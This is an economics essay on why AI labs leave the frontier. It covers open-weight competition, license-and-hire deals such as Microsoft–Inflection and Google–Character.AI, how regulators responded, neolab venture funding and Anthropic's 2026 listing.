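Open-weight models let companies enter the market without paying most of the fixed cost F. By December 2025, 75 developers had offered open models on OpenRouter, and 90 companies had sold inference, up from 27 a year earlier. Fourteen of the open models were each available from at least ten companies. But a company that runs an open model can't charge much for it. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores. Open weights therefore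 increase the number of sellers while making it harder for a developer behind the frontier to recover its training costs.

Closed models have kept most of the market even though open models are cheaper. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Either benchmarks don't measure something that customers value, or customers will pay more for support, privacy and a familiar brand.

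The supply of open weights also depends on companies continuing to release them. A later version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta, which had made the weights of its Llama models widely available, released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. In the paper's economic model, a developer may restrict openness because the tools and information it publishes also help customers adopt a competitor's model.

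Distillation, which trains a model on a leader's outputs, also weakens the leaders. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek cited research showing that such models could imitate a leader's answers to general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Followers have since come within months of the frontier, though it is unclear how much of this is due to copying. Where copying works, a leader has less time to earn back the cost of an improvement, so it has less reason to invest in one. This could leave room for more labs, but they would probably advance more slowly.

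Easy switching helps newcomers, since customers can move to a better model soon after its release. Fradkin found that usage of new models jumped at first and settled within a few weeks. But easy switching also makes it harder to charge more than a competitor. That leaves each lab with less money to cover F, so it is harder to stay in the market.

Business customers may find it hard to switch AI suppliers. In Xu and colleagues' economic model, a company that builds an app gets better at adapting the AI model it uses, and loses some of that knowledge if it changes supplier. When this effect is strong, the AI developer charges a low fee at first so that the customer gains experience with its model and stays. A lab short of money would struggle to do this because it needs the income now. This kind of lock-in would therefore favour the labs with the most patient investors.

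### Why a trailing lab differentiates

The two-lab example also shows why a follower might not want to catch up. Both margins are proportional to g, the gap in quality. If the follower closed the gap, neither lab could charge more than its running costs. Shaked and Sutton (1982) developed this idea in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, where firms choose different qualities to reduce price competition.

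This makes it harder to test the claim that compute costs push labs away from the frontier. A lab with plenty of money might choose to offer something different because matching the leader would reduce both labs' profits.

Selling a slightly worse model is risky too. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theoretical market in which customers who value AI least switch to cheap open models, while those who value it most stay with premium ones. The premium seller lowers its prices for the customers in between to keep them. A closed model that is neither the best nor the cheapest would compete for those customers against both the open models and the premium seller's lower prices.

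A trailing lab can do better by offering something that some customers prefer even at the same price. Economists call this horizontal differentiation. In vertical differentiation, everyone agrees which product is better. Fradkin found signs of horizontal differentiation in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, without its reasoning mode, scored lower on a coding benchmark, yet developers used it more. But this evidence is weakened because Google limited how much people could use the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

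Two new models also appeared to take far fewer customers from other labs than one would expect if everyone simply bought the best model for the price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from the previous Claude model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious loss to any competitor. But OpenRouter's total usage grew about fivefold in the three months Fradkin studied, which could have hidden some of the losses.

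### Consumer or business?

A lab behind the frontier should look for uses where the best model isn't much better than a good one. One such use is role-play, including conversations with AI characters, which accounted for about 15% of OpenRouter's tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that it relied on models well below the frontier. Shapes Inc, a chat app in Fradkin's data, mainly used a cheap Google model and a small open one from Meta. A lab could therefore run a companion app without a frontier model, which supports part of the claim about consumer products.

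But the same is true of some business uses. Translation required even less capable models, and legal users paid only $0.16 per million input tokens. A lab that left the frontier could sell models to companies for either use.

Even when a weak model is good enough for a use, that use may not be profitable. If a small free model can run a companion app, many competitors can offer one, and a lab that trains its own model has costs that they don't. Building on another company's model is risky too. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled two companies that pay a provider to fine-tune its model for their products. As compute got cheaper, the provider's profits rose, but the two companies' profits could fall.

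Theory doesn't predict which products a trailing lab will choose. In *Multiproduct Firms and Market Structure* (1990), Shaked and Sutton explain that models of horizontal differentiation usually allow several outcomes, such as a few firms each offering many products or many firms each offering one. The outcome can depend on details that are hard to measure. A frontier lab could also enter a niche by adapting a model it has already paid for.

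A trailing lab's choice therefore probably depends on what it built before it fell behind. The same compute costs could push a lab with a large daily audience toward consumers, but lead a lab whose staff know how to fit a model into a bank's or hospital's systems to focus on businesses.

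## What became of the labs that stopped building frontier models?

Since 2024, several labs that set out to build frontier models have stopped, most of them through license-and-hire deals with large technology companies. Nearly all of these labs now sell to businesses. The main exception is Character.AI, which stopped building models but kept its companion app, so it best fits the claim that compute costs push labs toward consumer engagement products.

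### How a license-and-hire deal works

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) is the most detailed public account of such a deal. Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, sold Microsoft a non-exclusive license to its technology, so Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to other companies. Microsoft told the regulator that it needed the license so the people it hired could use what they already knew without risking a lawsuit.

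Microsoft made separate job offers to Inflection's employees, and no minimum number had to accept. It also paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Without such a waiver, a startup might sue a company that had hired almost all of its staff.

In these deals, the buyer pays the startup, which then pays its shareholders, rather than buying their shares directly as in an ordinary takeover. Character.AI's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the company's last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Poolside, a startup that builds coding models, plans to distribute a $6 billion license fee from the chipmaker Nvidia to its shareholders by the end of 2027. Investors can therefore get the kind of return a sale would have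 brought them without the company being sold.

The company left behind keeps its product, brand and users. It usually needs new managers and may need help running its systems. Microsoft agreed to have some of the engineers it had hired support Inflection for a transition period, and it increased its existing line of credit to the company. A buyer can also take a stake in what remains, as Nvidia did when it agreed to invest $1 billion in Poolside.

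When a company licenses out its technology and its top staff leave as part of the deal, the remaining business is usually worth much less than the deal. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for a license from Groq, which designs chips for inference, and to hire its top engineers. Eight months later, investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion, Dina reported.

### Why buyers prefer it to a merger

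Speed is the main business reason for an acquihire, according to the panelists in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. The buyer also avoids the startup's liabilities and unwanted assets. Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection was not an option because Microsoft had already built its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for another trademark or the users of Inflection's chatbot, Pi. A company that bought the whole of a companion app business popular with teenagers would also take on the risk of lawsuits over harm to them.

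Merger law provides another reason. US companies must notify the government before completing most deals worth more than $133.9 million, which gives regulators time to object. The rule covers purchases of shares or assets. It doesn't cover hiring, and it generally doesn't cover non-exclusive licenses, although it can cover exclusive ones. This helps explain why the licenses in these deals are almost always non-exclusive.

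The right to license the technology to others may be worth little once the staff have left. In a letter to Nvidia about the Groq deal, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that other companies would have less reason to license Groq's designs because the people who had been improving them now worked for Nvidia. The CMA similarly argued that AI models go out of date so quickly that the rights to them are unlikely to stay valuable without a team to keep developing them.

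### Character.AI already had its app

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google and founded Character.AI in late 2021 to build what they called personalized superintelligence. The company trained its own models from scratch and ran its companion app on them. By August 2024 it had raised $193 million.

Character.AI had raised very little for a frontier lab. If costs kept growing at the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the final training run of a leading model cost about $140 million by then, not counting experiments or salaries. The chips used to train GPT-4 had cost about four times as much as Character.AI had raised in total.

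In August 2024, Google agreed to a deal with Character.AI reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Google received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's models and hired both founders, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. According to Contrary Research's *Character.AI*, Shazeer joined the team building Google's Gemini models and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

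Dominic Perella, Character.AI's top lawyer, became interim chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes a staff retreat a few days after the announcement, where about 100 employees questioned him about the company's future. Perella later explained the change of course to the Financial Times, saying that it had become "insanely expensive to train frontier models" and that even a very large startup budget could hardly finance it (quoted in Benzinga's *After Google's $2.7B Acquisition Of Founders And Staff*). The company switched to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

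Perella's explanation is good evidence that compute costs led Character.AI to stop building frontier models. It is much weaker evidence that they led the company to build an engagement product, because it had launched its app about two years earlier. In February 2024 the app already received between 5% and 10% of UK visits to the 14 chatbot sites that the CMA compared, behind only ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

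The deal did make the company more dependent on the app, because the researchers who might have taken the company in another direction had left. Most of the staff who stayed worked on the product, and The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reports that they would focus on developing it and supporting its users. Rising costs may therefore leave a lab with an engagement product as its only business, even if they weren't the reason the lab created it.

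Character.AI used Google's money to buy out its investors and gave ownership to its employees, according to Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a brief summary of the Financial Times report. The company no longer had those investors to repay, so pressure from them is an unlikely reason for it to have kept the app. It still had to pay for inference.

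The app was a difficult business to fall back on. Huang and Martineau reported in *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* that user growth slowed sharply in late summer 2024, which Perella attributed partly to the return to school. PYMNTS reported that the company later explored a sale or new funding because its costs were rising.

### Inflection gave up on consumers

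Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 as a consumer company. In May 2023 it released Pi, a free product meant to be a companion and confidante that responded well to people's feelings. Of the labs that stopped building frontier models, Inflection had the product most like Character.AI's.

Inflection announced a $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023 and worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it described as one of the world's largest computing clusters. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees, and Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. Press reports put Microsoft's payments at about $650 million, most of it to license Inflection's models.

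The CMA removed many commercial details from its published decision, including most of what it heard about Inflection's difficulties. The remaining text mentions challenges in keeping Pi competitive with leading models. It also says the deal let the team continue its consumer work with Microsoft's financial resources. Even $1.3 billion, then, doesn't seem to have been enough for what the team wanted to do.

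Pi was also struggling to attract users. It ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK visits in February 2024, and its share stayed about the same while many competitors grew. The other AI companies the CMA consulted either saw Inflection as one competitor among many or didn't know enough about it to comment.

What remained of Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and began offering its model to businesses through an API and licensing partnerships. In August 2024 it limited how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips while it developed its business products. Under the claim about engagement products, a lab in this position should instead have tried to make more money from its users' attention.

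This makes sense if users cost more to serve than they bring in, and Pi's users paid nothing. Inflection could have tried advertising or subscriptions, but it had few users, and the people who had built Pi were now at Microsoft.

Selling to businesses didn't look especially promising either. Inflection had started work on an enterprise product before its hiring deal with Microsoft, but none of the potential customers the CMA consulted could name a feature that made Inflection's model more attractive than those of more established suppliers.

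The CMA found that the Inflection team continued its consumer work at Microsoft. Fridman (2026) likewise writes in a law review comment that Microsoft took over Inflection's old mission while Inflection changed direction. Cost pressure moved this project to a larger company, whereas the claim predicts that such products will collect at the labs that stop building frontier models.

### Other exits through 2026

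The table adds six companies that stopped trying to build frontier models or lost many of the people who built them. It leaves out Groq and the networking startup Enfabrica because they design hardware, though they made similar deals with Nvidia. Covariant is a borderline case because it trained models for robots. Windsurf is another because it mainly sold a code editor that relied on other companies' models, though it had started to train its own.

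| Company | Date | Deal and reported sum | Stated reason | What the remaining company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | License and hiring by Microsoft, about $650 million | Greater resources for the team; a new focus on business customers | Models and AI tools for businesses |
| Adept | June 2024 | License and hiring by Amazon, about $330 million | Funding its own models would have taken too much attention | Software agents for businesses |
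| Character.AI | August 2024 | License and hiring by Google, $2.7 billion | Frontier training too expensive; other firms' models available | A companion app |
| Covariant | August 2024 | License and hiring by Amazon, about $400 million | A chance to use its models at Amazon's scale | Software for warehouse robots |
| Aleph Alpha | September 2024 | No sale; change of strategy | A European language model was not enough of a business | AI software for companies and governments |
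| 01.AI | January 2025 | Pre-training team moved to Alibaba; no sum published | Only large technology companies could afford the biggest models | AI systems for businesses |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | License and hiring by Google, $2.4 billion; Cognition bought the rest | A planned sale to OpenAI had collapsed | Coding tools, as part of Cognition |
| Poolside | August 2026 | License and job offers from Nvidia, $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Could not raise money in time to secure chips | Coding models, mainly for government and defence |

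Poolside gave the most specific account of running out of money. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy* (2026) summarises a letter in which the company told shareholders it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a 40,000-chip cluster. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The company also wrote that data center space and contracts for computing capacity had become as much of a constraint as money.

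The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* cites people familiar with the matter, who said the two companies ended their contract because Poolside hadn't got the first group of chips running by CoreWeave's deadline. Poolside was also asking investors to value it at $12 billion, four times its previous valuation. Investors may have doubted the price or the company's ability to build the cluster, rather than the value of training another model.

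Poolside may not have stopped building frontier models for good. Its founders are staying, and it can still use the software it licensed to Nvidia. But Nvidia offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees, who would work on Nvidia's own open-weight models. Poolside told investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acquihire, which means buying a company mainly to get its staff.

Windsurf shows that the company left behind can do well if someone buys it. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and several of its researchers. Three days later Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the business, including the product and brand. Windsurf had about $82 million in annualized revenue and more than 350 business customers. Cognition reported that the purchase more than doubled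 its annualized revenue, and in September 2025 it raised $400 million at a valuation of $10.2 billion.

Windsurf's existing customers made it worth buying. Cognition could sell them its agent as well as the editor, and didn't need the departed researchers to keep the editor running. A startup whose main asset was an unfinished model would have had much less to offer a buyer after its researchers left.

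### Where the companies ended up

Seven of the eight companies, counting Windsurf as part of Cognition, went on to sell to businesses or governments, and one to consumers. None closed as an immediate result of stopping frontier model development. Without the borderline cases, Covariant and Windsurf, five went on to sell to businesses or governments and one to consumers.

No company in the table started an engagement product after it stopped building frontier models. Character.AI already had one, and Inflection moved away from its own. MiniMax earns money from companion apps but still trains models, so it is not an example of a lab that stopped. In these cases, a lab's existing products and remaining staff seem to have influenced who its customers were more than compute costs did.

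The table is evidence against a strong tendency for labs that leave the frontier to turn to engagement products, but it covers too few labs to rule out a weak one. None of the seven labs other than Character.AI made that turn. If leaving the frontier led one lab in three to do so, the chance of this result would be (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. If it led only one in ten, the chance would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

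The eight companies are far from a random sample, although this calculation treats them as one. They are known because a large company paid for their staff or a prominent founder announced a change of strategy. The sample would probably miss a small lab that quietly stopped pre-training and built a chat app on an open-weight model, or one that ran out of money and closed. The true shares of consumer companies and closures could therefore both be higher.

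License-and-hire deals also tend to involve startups whose staff a large company wants. Those startups may be more likely to have business products, since the buyers sell cloud services and software to companies. Even competition authorities lack a full list of these deals. US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had got better at finding them early, but that the companies believe they don't have to report them.

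Survival is also harder to judge than the count suggests. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) describes the typical company left behind after an acqui-hire as effectively a shell. Some of the seven may be selling to businesses mainly in name, with few staff and little prospect of another model. A fair test would follow every lab that announced plans to build frontier models in, say, 2022 or 2023, and record what each sold three years later.

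### What competition authorities decided

The UK has given the fullest ruling. The CMA decided that the Inflection deal was a merger under UK law, then cleared it in September 2024. Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals who chose to leave and obtained a license that let them work freely. But the CMA found that Microsoft had gained a working team with shared knowledge and plans, which it couldn't have put together by recruiting the same number of engineers one by one. The regulator added that acquiring such a team could be enough for a merger even without a license.

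A merger must also be large enough for the CMA to review it. One way to qualify is for the two businesses to supply at least 25% of some product in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had a large influence over OpenAI, which brought the combined share of chatbot visits to 60–70%. Copilot and Pi had less than 5% each. Without ChatGPT, the deal would have failed the 25% test, so a similar deal by a company with few chatbot users might escape review.

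The CMA then cleared the deal because it considered Pi too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Other companies could copy Pi's features if customers came to value them, and Inflection would have had trouble winning users from its rivals. If the CMA was right, the deal was more a result of concentration in the market than a cause of it.

The European Commission never decided whether the Inflection deal harmed competition. The Commission considered the deal a merger in substance. It was too small for an automatic EU review, but seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it. In September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a different case that the Commission couldn't accept such requests from countries that had no power to review a deal under their own laws. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter.

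According to Torys, the Commission has since encouraged member states to refer deals of this kind that fall below the usual thresholds. This can work for countries whose own laws let them call in smaller deals. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission also published a draft overhaul of its merger guidelines in the first half of 2026.

In the United States, the agencies can challenge a deal even if nobody reported it. FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A federal rule, which Warren and Blumenthal cited in their letter about Groq, also requires the agencies to ignore any device companies use to avoid reporting a merger and to judge the transaction by its substance. Fridman goes further and argues that the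 agencies should treat license-and-hire deals as asset purchases, which would make the larger ones subject to the usual reporting requirement.

The FTC had not adopted that position by June 2026. Ferguson told MLex that the agency was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient, and that it had asked the public for comments on these deals. Breaking up a completed deal is difficult, so the agency wants to learn about deals before they close. Ferguson also doubted that many buyers were trying to eliminate a competitor. He thought competition among language models was so strong that buyers were more likely to want the technology for their own products.

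Meador was more worried, and Torys quotes the commissioner's concern that a company might hire people mainly to keep them away from its rivals. Such hiring would matter even if the startup had no successful product, because engineers who can build frontier models are scarce. This concern carries less weight under the CMA's test because the test focused on how strongly Inflection competed in chatbots and models at the time.

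### Did compute costs cause the exits?

Most of the companies in the table blamed the cost of models or the difficulty of funding them. They had some reason to prefer this explanation, since it is easier to tell customers that training has become too expensive than that their models weren't good enough. Character.AI and Inflection are the best cases for checking it, because there is evidence about them beyond their own statements.

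A weak product explains part of what happened at Inflection. Pi was free and had few users, so investors had little reason to expect that a better model would pay for itself. This explains Character.AI less well, because its app was popular but had not earned enough to pay for frontier training. The effects of a weak product are also hard to separate from those of high compute costs, because revenue that would easily support an ordinary software company can be far too small for a lab that needs $140 million for a single training run.

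The price of talent probably mattered as well. Based on reported payments and approximate headcounts, Microsoft paid about $9 million per Inflection employee, Nvidia about $55 million per Poolside employee offered a job, and Google about $90 million per Character.AI employee who moved. The payments also covered technology, so these figures overstate the price of each person. But sums this large can make leaving attractive even to a lab that could afford to continue. Windsurf fits this explanation best, since it had a growing business and two large companies wanted it.

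People at both companies wanted different things, and the preferences of those who stayed after the deals help explain what each company did next. Character.AI's founders returned to research at Google, while many of the people who preferred working on the app stayed. At Inflection, the people who wanted to build consumer AI left for Microsoft, and those who remained turned to business customers.

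Merger law explains the form of the deals better than it explains why the labs stopped building frontier models. Aleph Alpha changed course without a license-and-hire deal, and 01.AI gave much the same reason as Character.AI, though it operated under Chinese law. Ferguson told companies in June 2026 that they no longer needed unusual structures to get a fair review, yet Nvidia used one for Poolside two months later. Nvidia may not have believed him, or it may have wanted the engineers and the software without the rest of the company.

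Of these labs, Poolside comes closest to showing that it would have continued with more funding, because it looked for $2 billion to keep training and couldn't find the money in time. Nvidia then agreed to pay three times that amount for a license, and Poolside gave the fee to its investors. Keeping the money would not have restored Poolside's earlier position, since many of the engineers it needed now had offers from Nvidia. Still, the payout suggests that these investors preferred a certain return to another attempt at the frontier, so Poolside's problem was partly a lack of investors willing to take the risk.

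## Can investors' money spare a new lab from needing a product?

At the end of 2025, Poolside tried to raise $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation but ran out of time. Another startup, Thinking Machines Lab, had already raised that amount at the same valuation in its first funding round. Investors have since put a billion dollars or more into several labs that have nothing to sell. A lab that can run on investors' money does not need to pursue consumers, even if its chips are expensive.

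### How much venture money goes to AI

Venture capital investors, who buy shares in young private companies, put $258.7 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. That was 61% of all venture capital, double the share in 2022. The five largest AI deals accounted for nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the AI total, while the median deal was worth $5 million.

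These figures come from Preqin, a firm that tracks private investments. They include investments by large companies in startups, but not what a listed company such as Google spends on its own AI. They also cover far more than labs; companies that provide computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion of the AI total. Databases differ in what they include. According to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), PitchBook, another data firm, counted $512 billion of venture investment in 2025. The OECD counted $427 billion. Both found that more than half went to AI.

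US venture money became much more concentrated in early 2026. The Venture Monitor, a quarterly report by PitchBook-NVCA (2026), counted $195.6 billion raised by five companies in the first quarter. Three of the five were OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The $195.6 billion was 73% of the US total of $267.2 billion, a figure from the same series cited in GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*. Over the first half of the year, AI companies took 86% of US venture money, SiliconANGLE reported.

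Large rounds then spread to more companies. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that ten rounds made up about 62% of the world's venture money in the first quarter. In KPMG's second-quarter report (2026), the top ten made up 46%. The database Crunchbase recorded 27 companies raising at least $1 billion each in the third quarter, more than ever before, and together they took about a third of the total. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) adds that half of the quarter's money went to companies less than about five years old. Newcomers could evidently still raise large sums after OpenAI and Anthropic had taken so much.

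### What counts as money raised

Funding databases usually record the sum a company announces, which can be more than the cash it has received. Investors may pay in instalments, some of which depend on the company meeting a target. A cloud company may pay partly in computing time, or invest on condition that the lab rents its chips. Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 100 US investors, reports that cloud companies tie their investments to long cloud contracts, and that Nvidia made more than $40 billion of AI equity investments in the first four months of 2026.

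Computing time from an investor is nearly as useful as cash to a lab that would have spent the cash on chips anyway. But the lab can't use it to pay salaries or buy from a cheaper supplier, and the investor sets the price used to count it toward the investment.

Huxiu also puts corporate investors' share of US AI venture deals at 87.9%. This figure probably includes the full value of every round that a corporate investor joined, as KPMG's count does, so it overstates how much of the money came from corporations. Still, most of the largest rounds seem to include a company that sells chips or cloud services.

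### Labs funded before they have a product

Investors call a new research-first company a neolab. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded one such company, Discovery Loop, with three longtime Google researchers in August 2026. On December 2, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The company hasn't disclosed its valuation. It has 43 staff and aims to build AI that can solve important problems in machine learning, science and engineering. Its AI agents have run more than 5,000 automated loops to try to improve its models and infrastructure. Discovery Loop has shared early results with a few companies, but *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes its commercial plans as undefined.

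Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab that started in late 2025, has made a narrower promise to train large models on less data and get more work out of each chip. It raised $180 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and another $1 billion nine months later at a valuation of $6 billion. The lab has no product and no revenue, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026).

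Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has released no research or products since it launched in 2024. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, a British research company, raised $1.1 billion in the second quarter.

Thinking Machines did go on to sell something, which is unusual for a neolab. It launched Tinker, a service that developers use to fine-tune models, and a model called Inkling, and by September 2026 its annualized revenue had reportedly passed $100 million. Rojas cites one count of 29 neolabs that had raised $23 billion in total, and another of more than 40 that had raised over $40 billion. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs studied had anything for sale.

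### What the money buys

The table compares these sums with the cost of staying at the frontier. For a single frontier training run, it uses both the $400 million implied by Poleg's chart of record runs and Matsuoka's estimate of $1.5 billion. The last column uses $9 billion a year, a lower bound on Anthropic's spending on research compute in early 2026.

| Lab | Money raised | Runs at $400 million each | Runs at $1.5 billion each | Weeks of research at Anthropic's pace |
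|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 2.8 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | 3.0 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 3.0 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion (seed round) | 5.0 | 1.3 | 12 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $5 billion (latest round) | 12.5 | 3.3 | 29 |

By the lower estimate, every one of these labs could pay for a frontier run, but none could pay for a full year of the research a leading lab does to decide what to train. If Discovery Loop spent its $1.2 billion on compute in the same proportions as OpenAI did in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs, it would have about $115 million for those runs, less than a third of the cost of the record run. The table also overstates how far the neolabs' money would go, because it omits salaries and because Anthropic's spending has risen since early 2026.

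The same money lasts much longer at a smaller scale. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would cover more than five years of research compute at Z.ai's rate of spending and more than eight at MiniMax's. These sums can therefore fund years of research, but not at the scale the leading labs currently use to reach the frontier. Prometheus, a US startup that raised $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026, is a rare exception because it could match Anthropic's early-2026 research spending for about 16 months.

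Some neolabs are betting that they won't need to match the leading labs' spending on compute. If Flapping Airplanes finds a way to train good models on far less data, a frontier model could become affordable for a company of its size. But it would have to keep the method secret, because a leading lab that learned of it could apply it with many times more chips, and the gap in quality would open again. Dean reports that Discovery Loop's staff are at least ten times as productive per person as those he has seen elsewhere, but he doesn't say how he measured this. Even if he is right, higher productivity saves mostly on salaries, and compute is the larger expense.

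Cheaper chip rental would help too. The cost of renting chips was falling in early December 2026, according to a report in The Information that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* summarised. Amit Jain, who runs Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. Lower rents let a neolab get more computing for the same money, but they also help larger labs that rent, so they don't necessarily bring the neolab closer to the leaders.

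### Money for consumer AI

Investors have not funded consumer AI products generously outside the largest labs, which suggests that they aren't pushing labs toward such products. Dina (2026) reported in *An a16z partner is leaving to raise $100m for consumer AI* that consumer AI startups other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $17.5 billion in 2025, only 3.6% more than the year before. Total US venture investment in AI nearly doubled over the same period, according to figures in the NVCA (2026) yearbook. The comparison is rough because the US total includes the three big labs. In the third quarter of 2026, KPMG saw investors' attention broadening beyond consumer apps and foundation models toward business software, robots and infrastructure.

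The investor in Dina's headline is Bryan Kim, who left the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz to start Mido Capital. Kim plans to raise about $100 million for a first fund that will back consumer AI and other young companies. The fund would be a twelfth the size of Discovery Loop's seed round. Dina describes Kim as betting on companies that build on cheap AI, not on labs that compete to supply it.

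A lab that wants to raise a billion dollars therefore seems to do better with a research plan and well-known founders than with a companion app. This counts against the idea that investors steer labs toward consumers. But scarce funding could push companies that already make consumer apps toward advertising or other ways of making money from users' attention. A startup that can't easily raise another round has to earn money from its users sooner, and these options become harder to refuse if it can't persuade them to subscribe.

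### How the need for revenue comes back

Startups usually raise money in stages, and investors expect more at each one. According to the OECD, seed money usually pays for a proof of concept and early model development, the next rounds pay for a product and its first customers, and later rounds pay for expansion and preparation for a sale or stock market listing. A neolab has raised a billion dollars at the first stage, but it still has to go through the later ones.

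A high valuation also sets a high target. Suppose, for illustration, that the investors who valued Flapping Airplanes at $6 billion want a return of 30% a year for five years. The company would then have to be worth about $22 billion. If buyers pay ten times annual revenue, the company would need about $2.2 billion a year in sales, and more if it issues new shares along the way. A lab that raises money at a lower valuation can satisfy its investors with a smaller business.

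Missing the target can be expensive. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, during an earlier boom, trade privately at a 59.1% discount, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). A neolab in that position could probably still raise money, but at a price that would leave its founders and staff owning much less of the company.

A license-and-hire deal can give investors an exit even if the lab has no revenue. At the roughly $55 million per person that Nvidia paid in the Poolside deal, Discovery Loop's 43 staff would bring in about $2.4 billion, twice what its investors have put in. The founders and staff would presumably take a share of that as part owners, and Nvidia was also paying for technology. Still, some investors could do well from a neolab that never sells anything. This would be much harder at Flapping Airplanes, whose valuation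 comes to around $250 million per employee, far above the price per person in any of the earlier deals. Its investors need the research to work, or buyers to pay even more than they have so far.

A new lab can also earn revenue without a consumer engagement product. Thinking Machines earns at least part of its money from developers who fine-tune models. Its revenue of $100 million a year would pay for only about four days of Anthropic's research compute, but the company can show it to investors in its next funding round.

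### Anthropic's listing and the fall in AI shares

A stock market listing can raise far more than a private round. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on November 19, 2026, passing SpaceX's $75 billion from June as the largest IPO ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives the company's starting valuation as $1.5 trillion, which means it sold only about 5% of itself.

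Even this sum, raised in the largest stock sale in history, wouldn't free Anthropic from needing customers. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, and at that rate $81.3 billion would last two years without revenue. If that spending kept growing fourfold a year, the money would run out in under eleven months. A neolab can go without revenue because it spends so much less than a frontier lab.

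Listing also changes who puts pressure on a lab. Shareholders can't demand their money back, but they see results every quarter and can sell on any trading day. Many of Anthropic's shareholders are members of the public, for whom the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. If the share price falls by 25%, a lab that wants to raise more money has to issue a third more shares for the same cash. Staff paid partly in stock may also ask for more of it, or for cash.

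AI shares had fallen sharply that autumn, so Anthropic's listing tested whether a leading lab could still raise money in a bad market. The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the sale price, on a day when US stock indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently still willing to back Anthropic, though that is little evidence about weaker labs. OpenAI had already put off its own listing until 2027.

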